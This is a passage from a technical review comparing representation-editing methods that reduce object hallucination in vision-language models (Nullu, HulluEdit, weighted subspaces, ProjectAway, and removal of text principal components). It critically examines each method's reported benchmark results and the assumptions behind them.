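o(x⁺ − x⁻)ᵀ,

where x⁺ and x⁻ are the states for the hallucinated and the truthful text, and o is the output vector of a word. Such a term affects an input x only through the inner product (x⁺ − x⁻)·x. DPO therefore changes how the matrix responds to its input along the directions that Nullu deletes.

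However, DPO only loosely resembles projection. The DPO gradient contains another term for the difference between the two output words. DPO also takes many steps, and it can strengthen or reverse the model's response to a direction, while projection can only set it to zero.

### Fewer invented objects

Yang and colleagues had three models describe each of 500 images in at most 64 tokens. The table compares Nullu with two standard ways of generating text. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, while beam search keeps several candidate texts and continues each one.

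| Model | Rank k | CHAIR_S, greedy | CHAIR_S, beam search | CHAIR_S, Nullu | CHAIR_I, greedy | CHAIR_I, Nullu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4 | 20.4 | 19.5 | 15.2 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 8 | 32.4 | 30.1 | 21.4 | 12.2 | 9.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 32 | 22.9 | 20.3 | 15.6 | 8.6 | 5.8 |

According to Yang and colleagues' supplementary settings, Nullu used beam search with three candidates on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. It should therefore be compared with beam search on these models, which reduces its improvement from 5.2 to 4.3 points on LLaVA-1.5 and from 11.0 to 8.7 points on MiniGPT-4. On mPLUG-Owl2, Nullu used a single candidate, so its improvement remains 7.3 points.

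Yang and colleagues' results on an offline version of POPE suggest that the drop in scores wasn't caused by the models mentioning fewer objects. The offline version checks whether a model's descriptions mention the objects on POPE's lists, instead of asking the model about them. Without the edit, LLaVA-1.5's descriptions mentioned 64.1% of the listed objects that were in the image, compared with 63.6% with the edit. On mPLUG-Owl2, the share rose from 60.3% to 61.6%. The published precision and recall imply that the rate of mentioning absent objects fell in the adversarial setting, from 10.1% to 8.5% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 11.9% to 7.8% on mPLUG-Owl2.

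The edit doesn't slow the model down. Yang and colleagues measured the same number of tokens per second for the edited model as for unedited LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding, and about seven times as many as for OPERA, a method that intervenes while the model generates text. However, the score of 15.2 comes from beam search with three candidates, which takes more computation than greedy decoding.

### The choice of rank and layers

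Yang and colleagues varied the rank and the edited layers on LLaVA-1.5.

| Rank (16 layers edited) | CHAIR_S | | Layers edited (rank 4) | CHAIR_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.2 | | 16–32 | 15.2 |
| 4 | 15.2 | | 24–32 | 16.2 |
| 8 | 17.8 | | 28–32 | 18.2 |
| 16 | 17.2 | | 31–32 | 16.4 |

Nullu concludes from its best result, at rank 4, that the hallucination subspace may have a low rank. But the subspaces are nested, so the rank-8 edit removes the same four directions as the rank-4 edit, plus four more. If the first four directions held the hallucinated component and the rest were irrelevant, the score should have stayed near the rank-4 result of 15.2. The increase to 17.8 suggests either that the additional directions carry information the model needs to describe images correctly, or that the score varies by a few points by chance. The standard deviation across three repeats was 2.8 points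 for the unedited model and 0.6 for Nullu at rank 4.

Removing only the first two directions had almost no effect. The improvement therefore depends on the third or fourth direction, alone or combined with the others. The third and fourth account for less of the squared length of the differences than the first two, so the directions along which the descriptions differ most are not necessarily the ones that matter most for hallucination.

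Editing only the last two layers achieved most of the improvement. The best rank varied between models, from 4 to 32, and for mPLUG-Owl2 it was 32 on CHAIR but 16 on POPE. Yang and colleagues say they found these values by trying several. The rank-4 scores in this test are identical to the main results, so the team apparently chose the rank on the same images they used for the final comparison. This tends to make the result look slightly better than it would on new images.

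### Better perception or fewer "yes" answers

In POPE's random setting, Nullu raised MiniGPT-4's accuracy from 64.3% to 77.2%. The model also answered "yes" much less often. Its "yes" answers fell from 97.1% to 78.5% of questions about objects that were present, and from 68.5% to 24.1% of questions about objects that were absent.

Signal detection theory provides a way to separate a model's readiness to say "yes" from its ability to tell present objects from absent ones. It assumes that the model has a certain amount of evidence for each object and answers "yes" above some threshold. If the evidence follows normal distributions with equal spread for present and absent objects, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

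d′ = z(rate of correct "yes") − z(rate of false "yes"),

where z converts a rate into the corresponding position on the normal curve. Moving the threshold changes both rates but leaves d′ the same.

In the random setting, MiniGPT-4's d′ rose from 1.42 to 1.49 after the edit. Under these assumptions, the unedited model could have reached about 76% accuracy with a better threshold alone, close to the 77.2% the edited model reached. In the popular setting d′ rose from 0.91 to 1.09, and in the adversarial setting from 0.78 to 0.91. Nullu therefore seems to have improved MiniGPT-4's perception somewhat, but most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer "yes" answers.

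The other two models gained between 0.5 and 1.7 points. LLaVA-1.5 also answered "yes" less often. On mPLUG-Owl2, Nullu slightly increased correct "yes" answers and slightly reduced false ones, which a change of threshold alone can't do.

Yang and colleagues also report that Nullu raised LLaVA-1.5's total score on MME from 1,568 to 1,682. More than a third of this increase came from questions that require reading text in an image, where the score rose from 76 to 122. It isn't obvious why removing a subspace for invented objects should help with reading. When Wu and colleagues tested REVIS, unedited LLaVA-1.5 scored 1,754, higher than Yang and colleagues' score with Nullu. Yang and colleagues' test setup may have lowered the unedited model's score, for example through the prompt or the method of extracting answers.

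On LLaVA-Bench, a set of 24 images with demanding questions, GPT-4V rated the answers of all three edited models as more accurate and more detailed. For LLaVA-1.5, accuracy rose from 5.9 to 6.5 out of 10 and detail from 5.0 to 5.6. Unlike VTI on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Nullu shows no loss of general ability in these tests, although 24 images are a small sample.

### Does the subspace contain language priors?

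Yang and colleagues interpret the subspace as the language model's prior, meaning what the model tends to write regardless of the image. To find the words associated with each direction, they multiplied it by the matrix that turns a final hidden state into word scores and looked at the highest-scoring words. These included "notable", "left", "nearby", "background" and "middle" for layer 20 of LLaVA-1.5, and "position", "towards", "closer" and "nearby" for layer 27.

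They then had LLaVA-1.5 describe distorted images. These images give the model less visual information, so it relies more on its language prior, and the words it used often overlapped with the decoded ones. Both Nullu and visual contrastive decoding, which also targets the language prior, made these words less frequent in descriptions of normal images.

The evidence fits their interpretation but also fits others. Words such as "left" and "background" are common in any detailed scene description, and the decoded lists contain hardly any object names. Yang and colleagues chose the words for the frequency comparison from the decoded lists and show only the results they consider most representative. A comparison with equally common words that the directions don't decode to would be more informative.

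The decoding also has limits. The vectors v and −v span the same subspace, and an SVD can return either, but the highest-scoring words for one are the lowest-scoring words for the other. The decoding matrix is also designed for states after the last layer. States in layer 16 still pass through half of the network, so a direction there may not favour the same words as it would at the end.

One of Yang and colleagues' examples suggests a more specific reading, that the subspace might encode a tendency to keep listing objects. This would produce hallucinations once the model has listed the real ones. Given a painting of a dog in Renaissance dress, unedited LLaVA-1.5 invents two chairs, one "placed further away", a dining table "in the background", a bowl, a clock and a person, also in the background. The decoded words are those a writer needs to add objects to a scene in this way. With Nullu,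 the model instead describes the dress, compares the painting to the Mona Lisa, and mentions a landscape with a river. LLaVA-1.5 still mentioned almost as many real objects after the edit, whereas an edit that simply cut such lists short would lose real objects too.

### A check that is partly built in

Yang and colleagues give further evidence that the subspace represents hallucination. They took 100 test images on which Nullu had removed hallucinations. For each image, they subtracted the edited model's features from the original model's, scaled the difference to length 1, and measured the length of its projection onto the rank-4 subspace. The average length was 0.27 to 0.39, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for random vectors.

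The edit itself produces part of this result. If Nullu removes the subspace from the MLP's output, the immediate change in that output lies entirely within the subspace. Comparing the states before and after the edit therefore recovers the removed directions, even if they are unrelated to hallucination. Projecting out any other four directions and repeating the measurement would also give a larger value than for random vectors. If Nullu removes the subspace from the MLP's input, the link is less direct, because the MLP transforms the missing component before adding its result to the state.

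Random vectors are also a weak baseline. A random unit vector in 4,096 dimensions has an expected squared projection length of 4/4,096 onto a rank-4 subspace, which corresponds to a length of about 0.03. Hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, so two unrelated differences between hidden states can easily be more closely aligned than two random vectors.

The subspace contains only about 7 to 15% of the squared length of the difference between the original and edited features. The low percentage isn't evidence against Nullu, because the nonlinear steps in later layers can spread the effect of an edit over many other directions. For the same reason, the measurement is little help in identifying which part of the change prevented the hallucination.

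One way to avoid the circularity is to measure how much of the difference between new pairs of truthful and hallucinated descriptions lies in the subspace, because the edit plays no part in producing those differences. The later study of Prior Directions uses such a measure, called held-out capture.

Yang and colleagues also describe a more direct intervention, in which they projected the hidden states only at the point just before the model wrote the hallucinated word "person". The model then correctly wrote "mountain" instead. This shows the projection can change the decisive word, but it is a single example and doesn't include a projection along other directions for comparison.

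### HulluEdit: protecting the image's directions

Nullu deletes the same subspace from the features of every image. If a direction in that subspace helps the model both to invent chairs and to describe real ones, the model can no longer use it for either. *HulluEdit* (Lin, Fang et al., 2026) tries to prevent this by first determining which directions the current image uses and leaving those unchanged.

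The method stores the hidden states of the image tokens from one layer, layer 26 in the 7B models. It edits the state h in the last layer before the model chooses the next token:

1. Weight each image token by the softmax of its cosine similarity with h. The softmax turns the similarities into positive weights that sum to 1.
2. Apply an SVD to the weighted image tokens and keep the first eight directions, U.
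3. Take the hidden states of recently processed text, remove their components within U, and apply another SVD. Keep the first five directions, P.
4. Split h into its part within U, its part within P and the remainder: h = h_U + h_P + h_R.
5. Shrink the last two parts and leave h_U unchanged.

Lin and colleagues find the amount of shrinkage by looking for the smallest change to h that also makes the non-visual parts small. The solution is

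h′ = h_U + h_P / (1 + λₙ + λₚ) + h_R / (1 + λₙ).

The strength λₙ increases as the share of h's squared length in the visual subspace U decreases, and λₚ increases with the share in P. The method applies the edit only if the share in U is below one threshold or the share in P is above another.

If λₙ and λₚ are both 0.5, for example, the edit halves h_P, reduces h_R to two thirds, and leaves h_U unchanged. Models like LLaVA-1.5 rescale the final state to a standard size before computing the word scores, so multiplying the whole state by 1.5 doesn't change the scores. The edit therefore has the same effect as leaving h_R unchanged, multiplying h_P by 0.75, and multiplying h_U, the visual part, by 1.5.

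Because P is at right angles to U, shrinking h_P can't change h_U. Lin and colleagues describe this as a mathematical guarantee that the edit doesn't affect the visual component. The guarantee covers only the eight directions in U, within a space of 4,096 dimensions. Any visual information outside U belongs to h_P or h_R and shrinks. The SVD also picks the directions along which the image tokens are longest overall, which may reflect what all image tokens have in common more than what this image shows.

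P represents priors only indirectly. It consists of directions that are prominent in the preceding text and lie outside U, and it is built without comparing truthful with hallucinated statements or testing what the model would write without an image. The preceding text may describe the image correctly, so shrinking h_P could also suppress relevant context.

### Which parts of HulluEdit matter

Lin and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The unedited model's CHAIR_S is 20.4.

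| Version | CHAIR_S |
|---|---|
| Full method | 13.0 |
| Image directions from layer 20 | 19.7 |
| Image directions from layer 30 | 13.8 |
| Image directions from the last layer | 18.2 |
| Equal weights for all image tokens | 13.7 |
| P not restricted to directions outside U | 15.9 |
| Fixed strengths | 13.9 |
| No thresholds, edit every token | 22.9 |
| Shrink only h_R | 16.8 |
| Shrink only h_P | 14.7 |

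Restricting P to directions outside U lowered the score by 2.9 points, which supports protecting the visual part. But the method hardly reduced hallucination when the image directions came from layer 20, even though the guarantee holds for any layer. Protecting a subspace helps only if it contains the information the model needs, which the geometric guarantee doesn't ensure.

The thresholds had the largest effect. Without them, the edited model hallucinated more than the original. On LLaVA-1.5, REVIS depended on its risk threshold in a similar way, so deciding when to edit may matter as much as choosing the direction.

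Weighting the image tokens contributed little. Cosine similarities can differ by at most 2, and often differ by much less. If they range from 0 to 0.3, the softmax gives the most relevant token only 1.35 times the weight of the least relevant one. The visual subspace therefore changes less from word to word than the method's description implies.

On POPE, HulluEdit raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 87.8% to 90.4% in the random setting, 82.5% to 87.5% in the popular setting, and 77.6% to 82.5% in the adversarial setting. Lin and colleagues compare HulluEdit with visual contrastive decoding and several other methods, but not with Nullu. In their own POPE tests of Nullu on this model, Yang and colleagues found smaller gains, such as from 78.0% to 79.4% in the adversarial setting.

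On MME, scores rose for detecting objects (182 to 195), positions (104 to 127) and colours (153 to 160), but fell for counting (118 to 105). Lin and colleagues suggest that the remainder h_R may hold fine-grained information about numbers. They see this pattern as support for their separation of visual information from priors, but a loss in counting also means that the method suppressed some visual information. Yang and colleagues' supplementary table gives the same counting score for unedited LLaVA-1.5 with a standard deviation of 12.5 points, so the loss could also be due to chance.

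An example from the paper shows another possible side effect, repetition, which CHAIR doesn't penalise. For an image of a motorcycle next to a national forest sign, the unedited model describes a backpack that isn't there. HulluEdit avoids this mistake, but its description mentions the sign repeatedly, at one point stating that "the sign signifies national forest sign".

HulluEdit needs no second run of the model, but it has to compute new subspaces while the model writes. Lin and colleagues put the overhead at less than 2% of one layer's computation. That figure includes splitting and shrinking the state but not the two SVDs, which by their formula take up to about 29 million multiplications per token, compared with roughly 50,000 for the projections. The SVDs still take well under 1% of the billions of multiplications a 7B model performs per token, although an SVD usually runs less efficiently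 on GPUs than ordinary matrix multiplication. In their speed test, HulluEdit was moderately slower than basic decoding and much faster than OPERA.

### Several subspaces, weighted by input

In *Beyond Global Editing*, Cheraghian, Dastmalchi and colleagues (2026) keep Nullu's approach of fitting subspaces in advance but use several of them. They argue that inventing an object, misstating a real object's colour and misstating its position shift hidden states in different directions. A single SVD favours the most common type of error and may miss the rarer ones.

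They asked a language model to write false captions covering all these types, then computed token-averaged differences as in Nullu. They averaged each difference over the chosen layers and grouped the results with k-means, which assigns each vector to the cluster whose mean is nearest. An SVD of each cluster k gives a subspace with directions Vₖ. Unlike Nullu, the method uses the same subspaces in every layer it edits, which assumes that a type of hallucination has a similar direction throughout those layers.

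For a new image, the method runs the model twice, once on the intact image and once with 70% of the important regions hidden. It projects the change in the hidden states onto each subspace. The longer the projection, the larger the weight βₖ for that subspace. The weights sum to 1, and the program replaces every hidden state z in the chosen layers with

(I − P)z, where P = Σ βₖVₖVₖᵀ.

P is generally not a true projection, because it shrinks most components rather than removing them. If two subspaces are at right angles and each has a weight of 0.5, the edit halves the state's component in both. Applying the edit again would halve them once more, so P is not a true projection in this case either, contrary to the paper's claim. The edit completely removes any direction that all the subspaces share, whatever the weights. When the weights are nearly equal, the method therefore acts most strongly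 on what the types of hallucination have in common, much like a single global subspace.

Repeating the edit in several layers makes it stronger. With seven equally weighted subspaces, the edit in each layer removes a seventh of the component along a direction that belongs to only one of them. After 16 layers, about 8% of the original component would remain if no layer added anything to it. Nullu's weight edits don't accumulate this way.

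The weights rest on the assumption that hiding parts of an image shifts the states in the same direction as the hallucinations the model is prone to. Masking worked better than blurring the image or adding noise. The clusters may not correspond to types of error, since k-means could just as well have grouped the captions by topic. The best number of clusters was 7 for LLaVA-1.5, 11 for MiniGPT-4 and 5 for mPLUG-Owl2. Cheraghian and colleagues chose these numbers on training images and applied them to separate test images.

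They also varied the number of directions per cluster on LLaVA-1.5. BLEU measures how closely a caption's wording matches human-written captions, and higher is better.

| Directions per cluster | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR_S | 16.2 | 15.2 | 14.6 | 14.5 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 11.3 |
| BLEU | 15.6 | 15.5 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 13.4 | 12.9 | 12.7 |

Removing more directions kept reducing hallucination, but beyond four directions it also lowered BLEU. Choosing by CHAIR alone would mean removing 64 directions, but by then the captions were noticeably less similar to human-written ones. In Yang and colleagues' rank test, by contrast, removing larger subspaces made CHAIR worse. The two methods' results therefore conflict on whether additional directions contain more hallucination to remove.

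### Comparing the three methods

The following table shows the results that each group reports for its own method on image descriptions.

| Model | Method | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Nullu | 15.2 | 5.3 | 15.7 |
| | HulluEdit | 13.0 | 4.2 | 15.5 |
| | Weighted subspaces | 14.6 | 4.9 | 15.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Nullu | 21.4 | 9.0 | 14.8 |
| | HulluEdit | 23.6 | 8.3 | 14.8 |
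| | Weighted subspaces | 21.0 | 8.6 | 14.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | Nullu | 15.6 | 5.8 | 15.5 |
| | HulluEdit | 13.6 | 3.4 | 15.3 |
| | Weighted subspaces | 15.2 | 5.5 | 15.7 |

HulluEdit has the lowest scores on LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2, but on MiniGPT-4 it produces more descriptions containing an invented object than Nullu does. The weighted subspaces improve on Nullu's CHAIR_S by 0.4 to 0.6 points but need an extra run of the model on the masked image. They also involve more directions in total (28 instead of 4 on LLaVA-1.5, if all seven clusters use four), so the small gain could come from the extra directions rather than from adapting to each input.

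Neither successor independently tests Nullu. The results that Lin and colleagues and Cheraghian and colleagues list for Nullu and the older methods match those in Yang and colleagues' paper to the second decimal, which would be practically impossible if they had rerun the experiments. Each new method may therefore have described a different sample of images than Nullu did. Text generation also differed. Lin and colleagues sampled tokens at a low temperature, which almost always picks the most likely token, while Nullu used beam search on two of the models. On 500 images, an advantage of 0.4 points amounts to two descriptions, and HulluEdit's advantage of 2.2 points on LLaVA-1.5 amounts to eleven.

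## Removing object names and shared text patterns from image tokens

Nullu takes its directions from the difference between true and false captions. The two edits in this section take theirs from ordinary text and apply them only to image tokens. ProjectAway removes the direction of a single object's name, such as "chair", while a 2026 method removes the directions along which captions vary most. Both assume that image tokens and words share directions inside the language model, which researchers usually check with a tool called the logit lens.

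### Reading an image token as words

A language model multiplies the hidden state after its last layer by an output matrix W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a list of scores, and the softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same step to a hidden state h from an earlier layer:

softmax(W_U h).

The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the logit lens on GPT-2, a text-only model. The words the lens ranked most likely were sometimes nonsense in the earliest layers, then became plausible guesses, and often came close to the final prediction well before the last layer. The post attributes this to each layer adding an update to the state instead of replacing it, which keeps the vectors in roughly the same coordinate system. If every layer also rotated the space, the states would hold the same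 information but the lens would return nonsense. The lens therefore shows only part of what a state contains.

Reading words from image tokens requires more caution, because the model is trained to predict words only at text positions. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to judge whether any of the top five words for an image token fitted the image. Averaged over 15 models and all layers, the logit lens gave a fitting word for only 24% of the tokens. The paper's own method, which finds the words in about three million captions whose hidden states are most similar to the image token, gave a fitting word for 68%.

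The logit lens did worst in the early layers and reached 60 to 80% in the late layers of some models. It also tends to return a word that might come next. For a patch showing the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato". So a high logit-lens probability for "dog" is some evidence that an image token encodes a dog, but a low probability is weak evidence that it doesn't.

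### ProjectAway: detecting invented objects

Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, used the logit lens to find objects that a model mentions without having seen them. For an object o, they read its probability from every image token i in every layer l and keep the highest value:

c_o = max over l and i of softmax(W_U h_{l,i})_o.

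They call this the internal confidence. In LLaVA-1.5, it is the maximum of 32 × 576 = 18,432 probabilities, so the object's name needs to be readable at only one position in one layer. This partly makes up for the lens's failures elsewhere. In one caption, LLaVA places a dining table behind a man and a girl on a horse. The internal confidence is 96% for the horse and 2% for the table.

Jiang and colleagues tested how well internal confidence separates real from hallucinated objects in captions of 5,000 images, and compared it with the probability that the model assigned to the object's name when writing it. Internal confidence reached an AUROC of 0.83 for InstructBLIP and 0.68 for LLaVA-1.5. The output probability reached 0.55 and 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The image tokens therefore held some information about which objects were real that the output probability did not reflect.

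The readings also show roughly where an object is. Jiang and colleagues marked the patches with high confidence for an object and correctly classified 76.2% of pixels as object or background, compared with 67.3% using the model's attention to the image. But general names cause errors. "Person" often receives a low value, perhaps because the tokens give higher values to specific words such as "skier" or "doctor", so a person in the picture can be mistaken for a hallucination.

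### ProjectAway: removing the name

To remove an object, ProjectAway passes its name through the language model and takes the hidden state t of the name's last token in a chosen layer. It then edits the image tokens in one layer. If a token k has a positive inner product with t, the program replaces it with

k′ = k − α (k·t / ‖t‖²) t,

and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

With α = 1, this is projection removal for the tokens that point towards the name. Jiang and colleagues set α to 1.5 for InstructBLIP and 3.5 for LLaVA-1.5. The edit multiplies a token's component along t by 1 − α if it is positive and leaves it unchanged if it is negative. In LLaVA-1.5, a component of 2 becomes −5, while a component of −1 stays the same. The tokens that most resembled the object's name end up furthest on the opposite side. At these settings, the method steers tokens away from the name by an amount that depends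 on each token, although the paper describes it as orthogonalising them.

The direction for "chair" also contains whatever the hidden states of different words have in common, because ProjectAway doesn't subtract their average first. Part of the edit may therefore act on this shared component.

For the main test, Jiang and colleagues used human annotations of 5,000 images to sort the objects in each caption into hallucinated and real ones. They then removed the names of either group and had the model write a new caption.

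| Model | Names removed | Share of these gone from the caption (%) | Hallucinated objects, total | Real objects, total | CHAIR_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | None | – | 4,545 | 14,178 | 54.1 |
| | Hallucinated | 74.3 | 2,672 | 14,189 | 33.2 |
| | Real | 15.0 | 5,078 | 13,864 | 58.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | – | 4,372 | 15,053 | 51.1 |
| | Hallucinated | 72.8 | 3,348 | 15,061 | 35.5 |
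| | Real | 8.3 | 4,583 | 14,826 | 52.4 |

Removing one name at a time made the contrast even larger. In LLaVA, 86.0% of hallucinated objects disappeared from the caption, but only 6.9% of real ones did.

Removing hallucinated objects can also introduce new ones. LLaVA dropped about 73% of its hallucinated objects, yet the total fell by only 23%. If the removal rate covers all captions together, about 1,190 of the original hallucinations remained, and the other 2,160 or so in the new captions must have been new. The same calculation gives about 1,500 new ones for InstructBLIP. Removing one object changes the whole caption, and the model may replace the object with another guess. In one example, InstructBLIP's description of a coastline loses its boats and people but gains several cars.

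Jiang and colleagues conclude that hallucinated objects are easier to remove because the image tokens represent them more weakly, which fits the model's low internal confidence in them. Real objects are presumably harder to remove because the image tokens also encode their shape, parts and surroundings along other directions, which later layers can still use to recognise them. If so, the direction for the name "dog" is only a small part of how the model represents a dog in an image.

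But hallucinated objects might also disappear simply because the model was only slightly more likely to mention them than not, so almost any disturbance to the image tokens could change what it wrote. The edits with real names partly control for this, because they disturbed the image tokens in the same way but slightly increased total hallucinations. So the reduction depends on which names the edit removes. A fuller control would measure how often a particular hallucinated object disappears when the edit uses an unrelated word.

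In practice, new images have no annotations, so Jiang and colleagues removed every mentioned object whose internal confidence was below 0.2 in InstructBLIP or 0.1 in LLaVA. Some of these objects were real, but this did little harm because real objects mostly survive the edit. On 500 other images, the edit reduced the number of hallucinated objects from 564 with ordinary beam search to 419 in InstructBLIP, and from 583 to 444 in LLaVA. OPERA reduced them to 472 and 462.

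The method also reduced CHAIR_S from 23.8 to 17.2 in LLaVA-NeXT and from 9.2 to 6.6 in Cambrian-1, while the captions mentioned the same share of real objects as before. The best layers varied widely between models. The edit worked best in layer 19 of LLaVA, using the name's state from layer 21, and in layer 1 of InstructBLIP, using the state from layer 2. Most other layer combinations in InstructBLIP removed real objects from the captions. A large α made captions nonsensical and removed both real and hallucinated objects, so Jiang and colleagues allowed only settings that preserved the number of real objects.

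### The modality gap

ProjectAway relies on image tokens and text sharing some directions. Researchers disagree about how much the two should share, a dispute that began with CLIP. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate regions of their shared space, although training pulls matching pairs together. They called this separation the modality gap.

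A gap between image and text embeddings doesn't prevent CLIP from choosing the right caption. Adding the same vector g to every caption embedding t changes its inner product with an image embedding x from x·t to x·t + x·g. The extra term is the same for every caption, so the captions keep the same order before any rescaling.

Liang and colleagues trace the gap to two causes. An untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two separate encoders start with two different cones. Contrastive training then keeps the cones apart, at a distance that depends on the temperature, a scaling parameter in the loss. According to the overview in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025), others attribute the gap to mismatched pairs, too little training, or captions that contain less information than the images. The overview also notes that narrowing the gap after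 training can make a model worse at its tasks. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) confirms that the gap is still common in models of this type.

Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, argue that training brings image tokens too close to text in generative models, a problem they call over-alignment. Attention uses inner products to set how much one position draws on another, and in their view this forces image tokens into the region that text occupies. The tokens then take on statistical patterns of language that hide details of the image and cause hallucinations.

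The argument from attention is weaker than suggested. Attention multiplies the two hidden states by different learned matrices before taking the inner product, so it can compare vectors from different regions. Determining whether image tokens are too close to text therefore requires measurement.

### Removing the main directions of text

Saini and colleagues describe the region that text embeddings occupy by collecting the embeddings of caption tokens from the training data. They compute the average m of these embeddings and the principal components k₁, k₂ and so on, which are the directions in which the embeddings vary most around m. The first few components were nearly the same for several caption datasets.

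They then measure the alignment of an image token v by subtracting m and dividing the length of the part within the text components by the length of the whole:

‖P(v − m)‖ / ‖v − m‖,

where P projects onto the components. This score was high in the early and middle layers and fell considerably when they left out the first few components. Saini and colleagues infer that image tokens align with text mainly along those few directions.

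A modality gap, a constant offset between image and text tokens, could also produce a high score. Suppose every image token differs from the text average by 9 along k₁ and by 3 or −3 along a direction outside the text components. The score is then 9/√90, or about 0.95, even though the image tokens don't vary along k₁. Subtracting the average image token instead of the average text token would separate this offset from variation that image tokens share with text.

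The edit removes the first k components from each image token:

v′ = v − Σ ((v − m)·kᵢ) kᵢ, summed from i = 1 to k.

This edit resembles the mean-centred erasure in LEACE, but its centre is the average of the text. Every edited token therefore has the same component along kᵢ as the average caption token, m·kᵢ. If the text average is 2, an image token with a component of 5 ends up with 2. This erases the differences between image tokens along kᵢ and closes any gap between the image and text averages in that direction. Saini and colleagues say that a modality gap should exist, but their edit narrows it in the directions it changes.

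The table compares the results with the researchers' own test of Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering, a method by Yin and colleagues. Recall is the share of the objects in the images that the captions mention.

| Model | Method | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Recall (%) | POPE | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 35.24 | 10.40 | 67.10 | 87.3 | 2,328 |
| | Dynamic steering | 31.20 | 8.90 | 65.30 | 88.3 | 2,346 |
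| | Text components removed | 29.80 | 8.20 | 67.48 | 88.4 | 2,355 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 52.80 | 15.80 | 77.90 | 82.8 | 1,763 |
| | Dynamic steering | 48.80 | 14.40 | 77.60 | 83.6 | 1,770 |
| | Text components removed | 45.60 | 12.99 | 75.11 | 83.8 | 1,771 |

On Qwen2.5-VL, the edited model hallucinated less and still mentioned as many real objects. On LLaVA-1.5, recall fell by 2.8 points, so some, but not most, of the improvement came from mentioning fewer objects. If the scores count objects over all captions together, the number of real objects fell by about 4% and the number of hallucinated ones by about 23%. The gains on POPE and MME were small.

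The ranking of the methods is less certain, because Yin and colleagues' method lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S by only 4 points here, compared with about 20 in their own test. The edit may therefore have beaten a much less effective version of their method.

Saini and colleagues also looked at images that contain a dining table but none of the things that often accompany one, such as a person, a cup or a bottle. Removing the text components reduced hallucinations of these objects by more than half on average. This is consistent with the edit weakening expectations learned from text. But nearly any method that reduces hallucination would reduce these too, since these objects are among the most common hallucinations.

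### Training the connector without the text directions

In a second version, Saini and colleagues train the connector while removing the first two text components from its output, and keep the vision encoder and language model frozen. They compare this with the same training without the removal. CLAIR is a language model's rating, from 0 to 100, of how well a caption agrees with human-written ones. VRSBench contains aerial and satellite images, and TextCaps contains photographs with visible text.

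| Model | Dataset | Untrained | Ordinary training | Training with removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VRSBench | 63.90 | 72.30 | 74.70 |
| | TextCaps | 69.95 | 77.10 | 78.75 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VRSBench | 54.10 | 63.50 | 65.35 |
| | TextCaps | 56.60 | 60.30 | 63.80 |

Here "untrained" means without additional training on the dataset. Removing the two directions added 1.7 to 3.5 points in all four cases. Ordinary training accounted for most of the total improvement, except for LLaVA-1.5 on TextCaps. The consistent gain suggests that the connector works at least as well without these directions. It doesn't show that they carried a language bias, because blocking two other high-variance directions might also have helped, for example by limiting how closely the connector could fit the training captions.

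### Why a better probe score needs another explanation

The main evidence that text patterns hide visual information comes from linear classifiers, or probes. For every layer, Saini and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise 80 kinds of object from single image tokens. They scored each image by its highest-scoring token and measured how well these scores ranked images with an object above images without it. Removing the text components improved the ranking in every layer, which they take as a sign that the removal uncovers visual detail.

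But removing directions can't add linear information to a layer. A linear classifier with weights w and constant b gives an edited token v′ the score

w·v′ + b = w·(v − P(v − m)) + b = ((I − P)w)·v + (b + w·Pm),

where P now projects onto the removed components. The right-hand side is a linear classifier of the unedited token v, with weights (I − P)w and a different constant. Any score that a probe can compute after the edit was therefore available before it. The best possible linear probe on the original tokens is at least as good as the best one on the edited tokens.

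The better results must come from how the researchers fitted the probes, or from changes in later layers. The probes use ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus a penalty on large weights. With limited data, a probe may put weight on a prominent direction that happens to correlate with an object in the training images but not in new ones. Removing that direction before fitting prevents this.

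Taking the highest-scoring token can also cause errors. Suppose a few tokens in every image have a component of 100 along a text direction, while the rest are near 0. A probe weight of 0.02 on that direction raises their scores by 2, which may be enough to make one of them the highest-scoring token in every image, whether or not the image shows the object. A probe trained to rank whole images could learn to ignore that direction, but ridge regression minimizes squared error on single tokens instead.

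If the researchers remove the components in an early layer and let the model continue, the later layers also compute different states. This might make visual information easier to decode with a linear probe. That would be a real effect on the model, but it would not show that the removed components were a language bias. To help tell these explanations apart, the researchers could tune the penalty separately for each condition and test the effect of removing equally prominent directions unrelated to text.

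The logit lens examples are similarly ambiguous. In late layers, several image patches decode to punctuation or words like "a" and "in" before the edit, and to "bench", "deck" and "refrigerator" after it. The lens ranks words by their inner product with the hidden state, so removing a component that raises the scores of common words lets other words move up the ranking, and the score for "bench" may not have changed. Krojer and colleagues found fitting words for most image tokens in the unedited LLaVA-1.5 by comparing them with words in context, which suggests that the visual content was already there but the logit lens did not show it.

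### Marking an object as relevant

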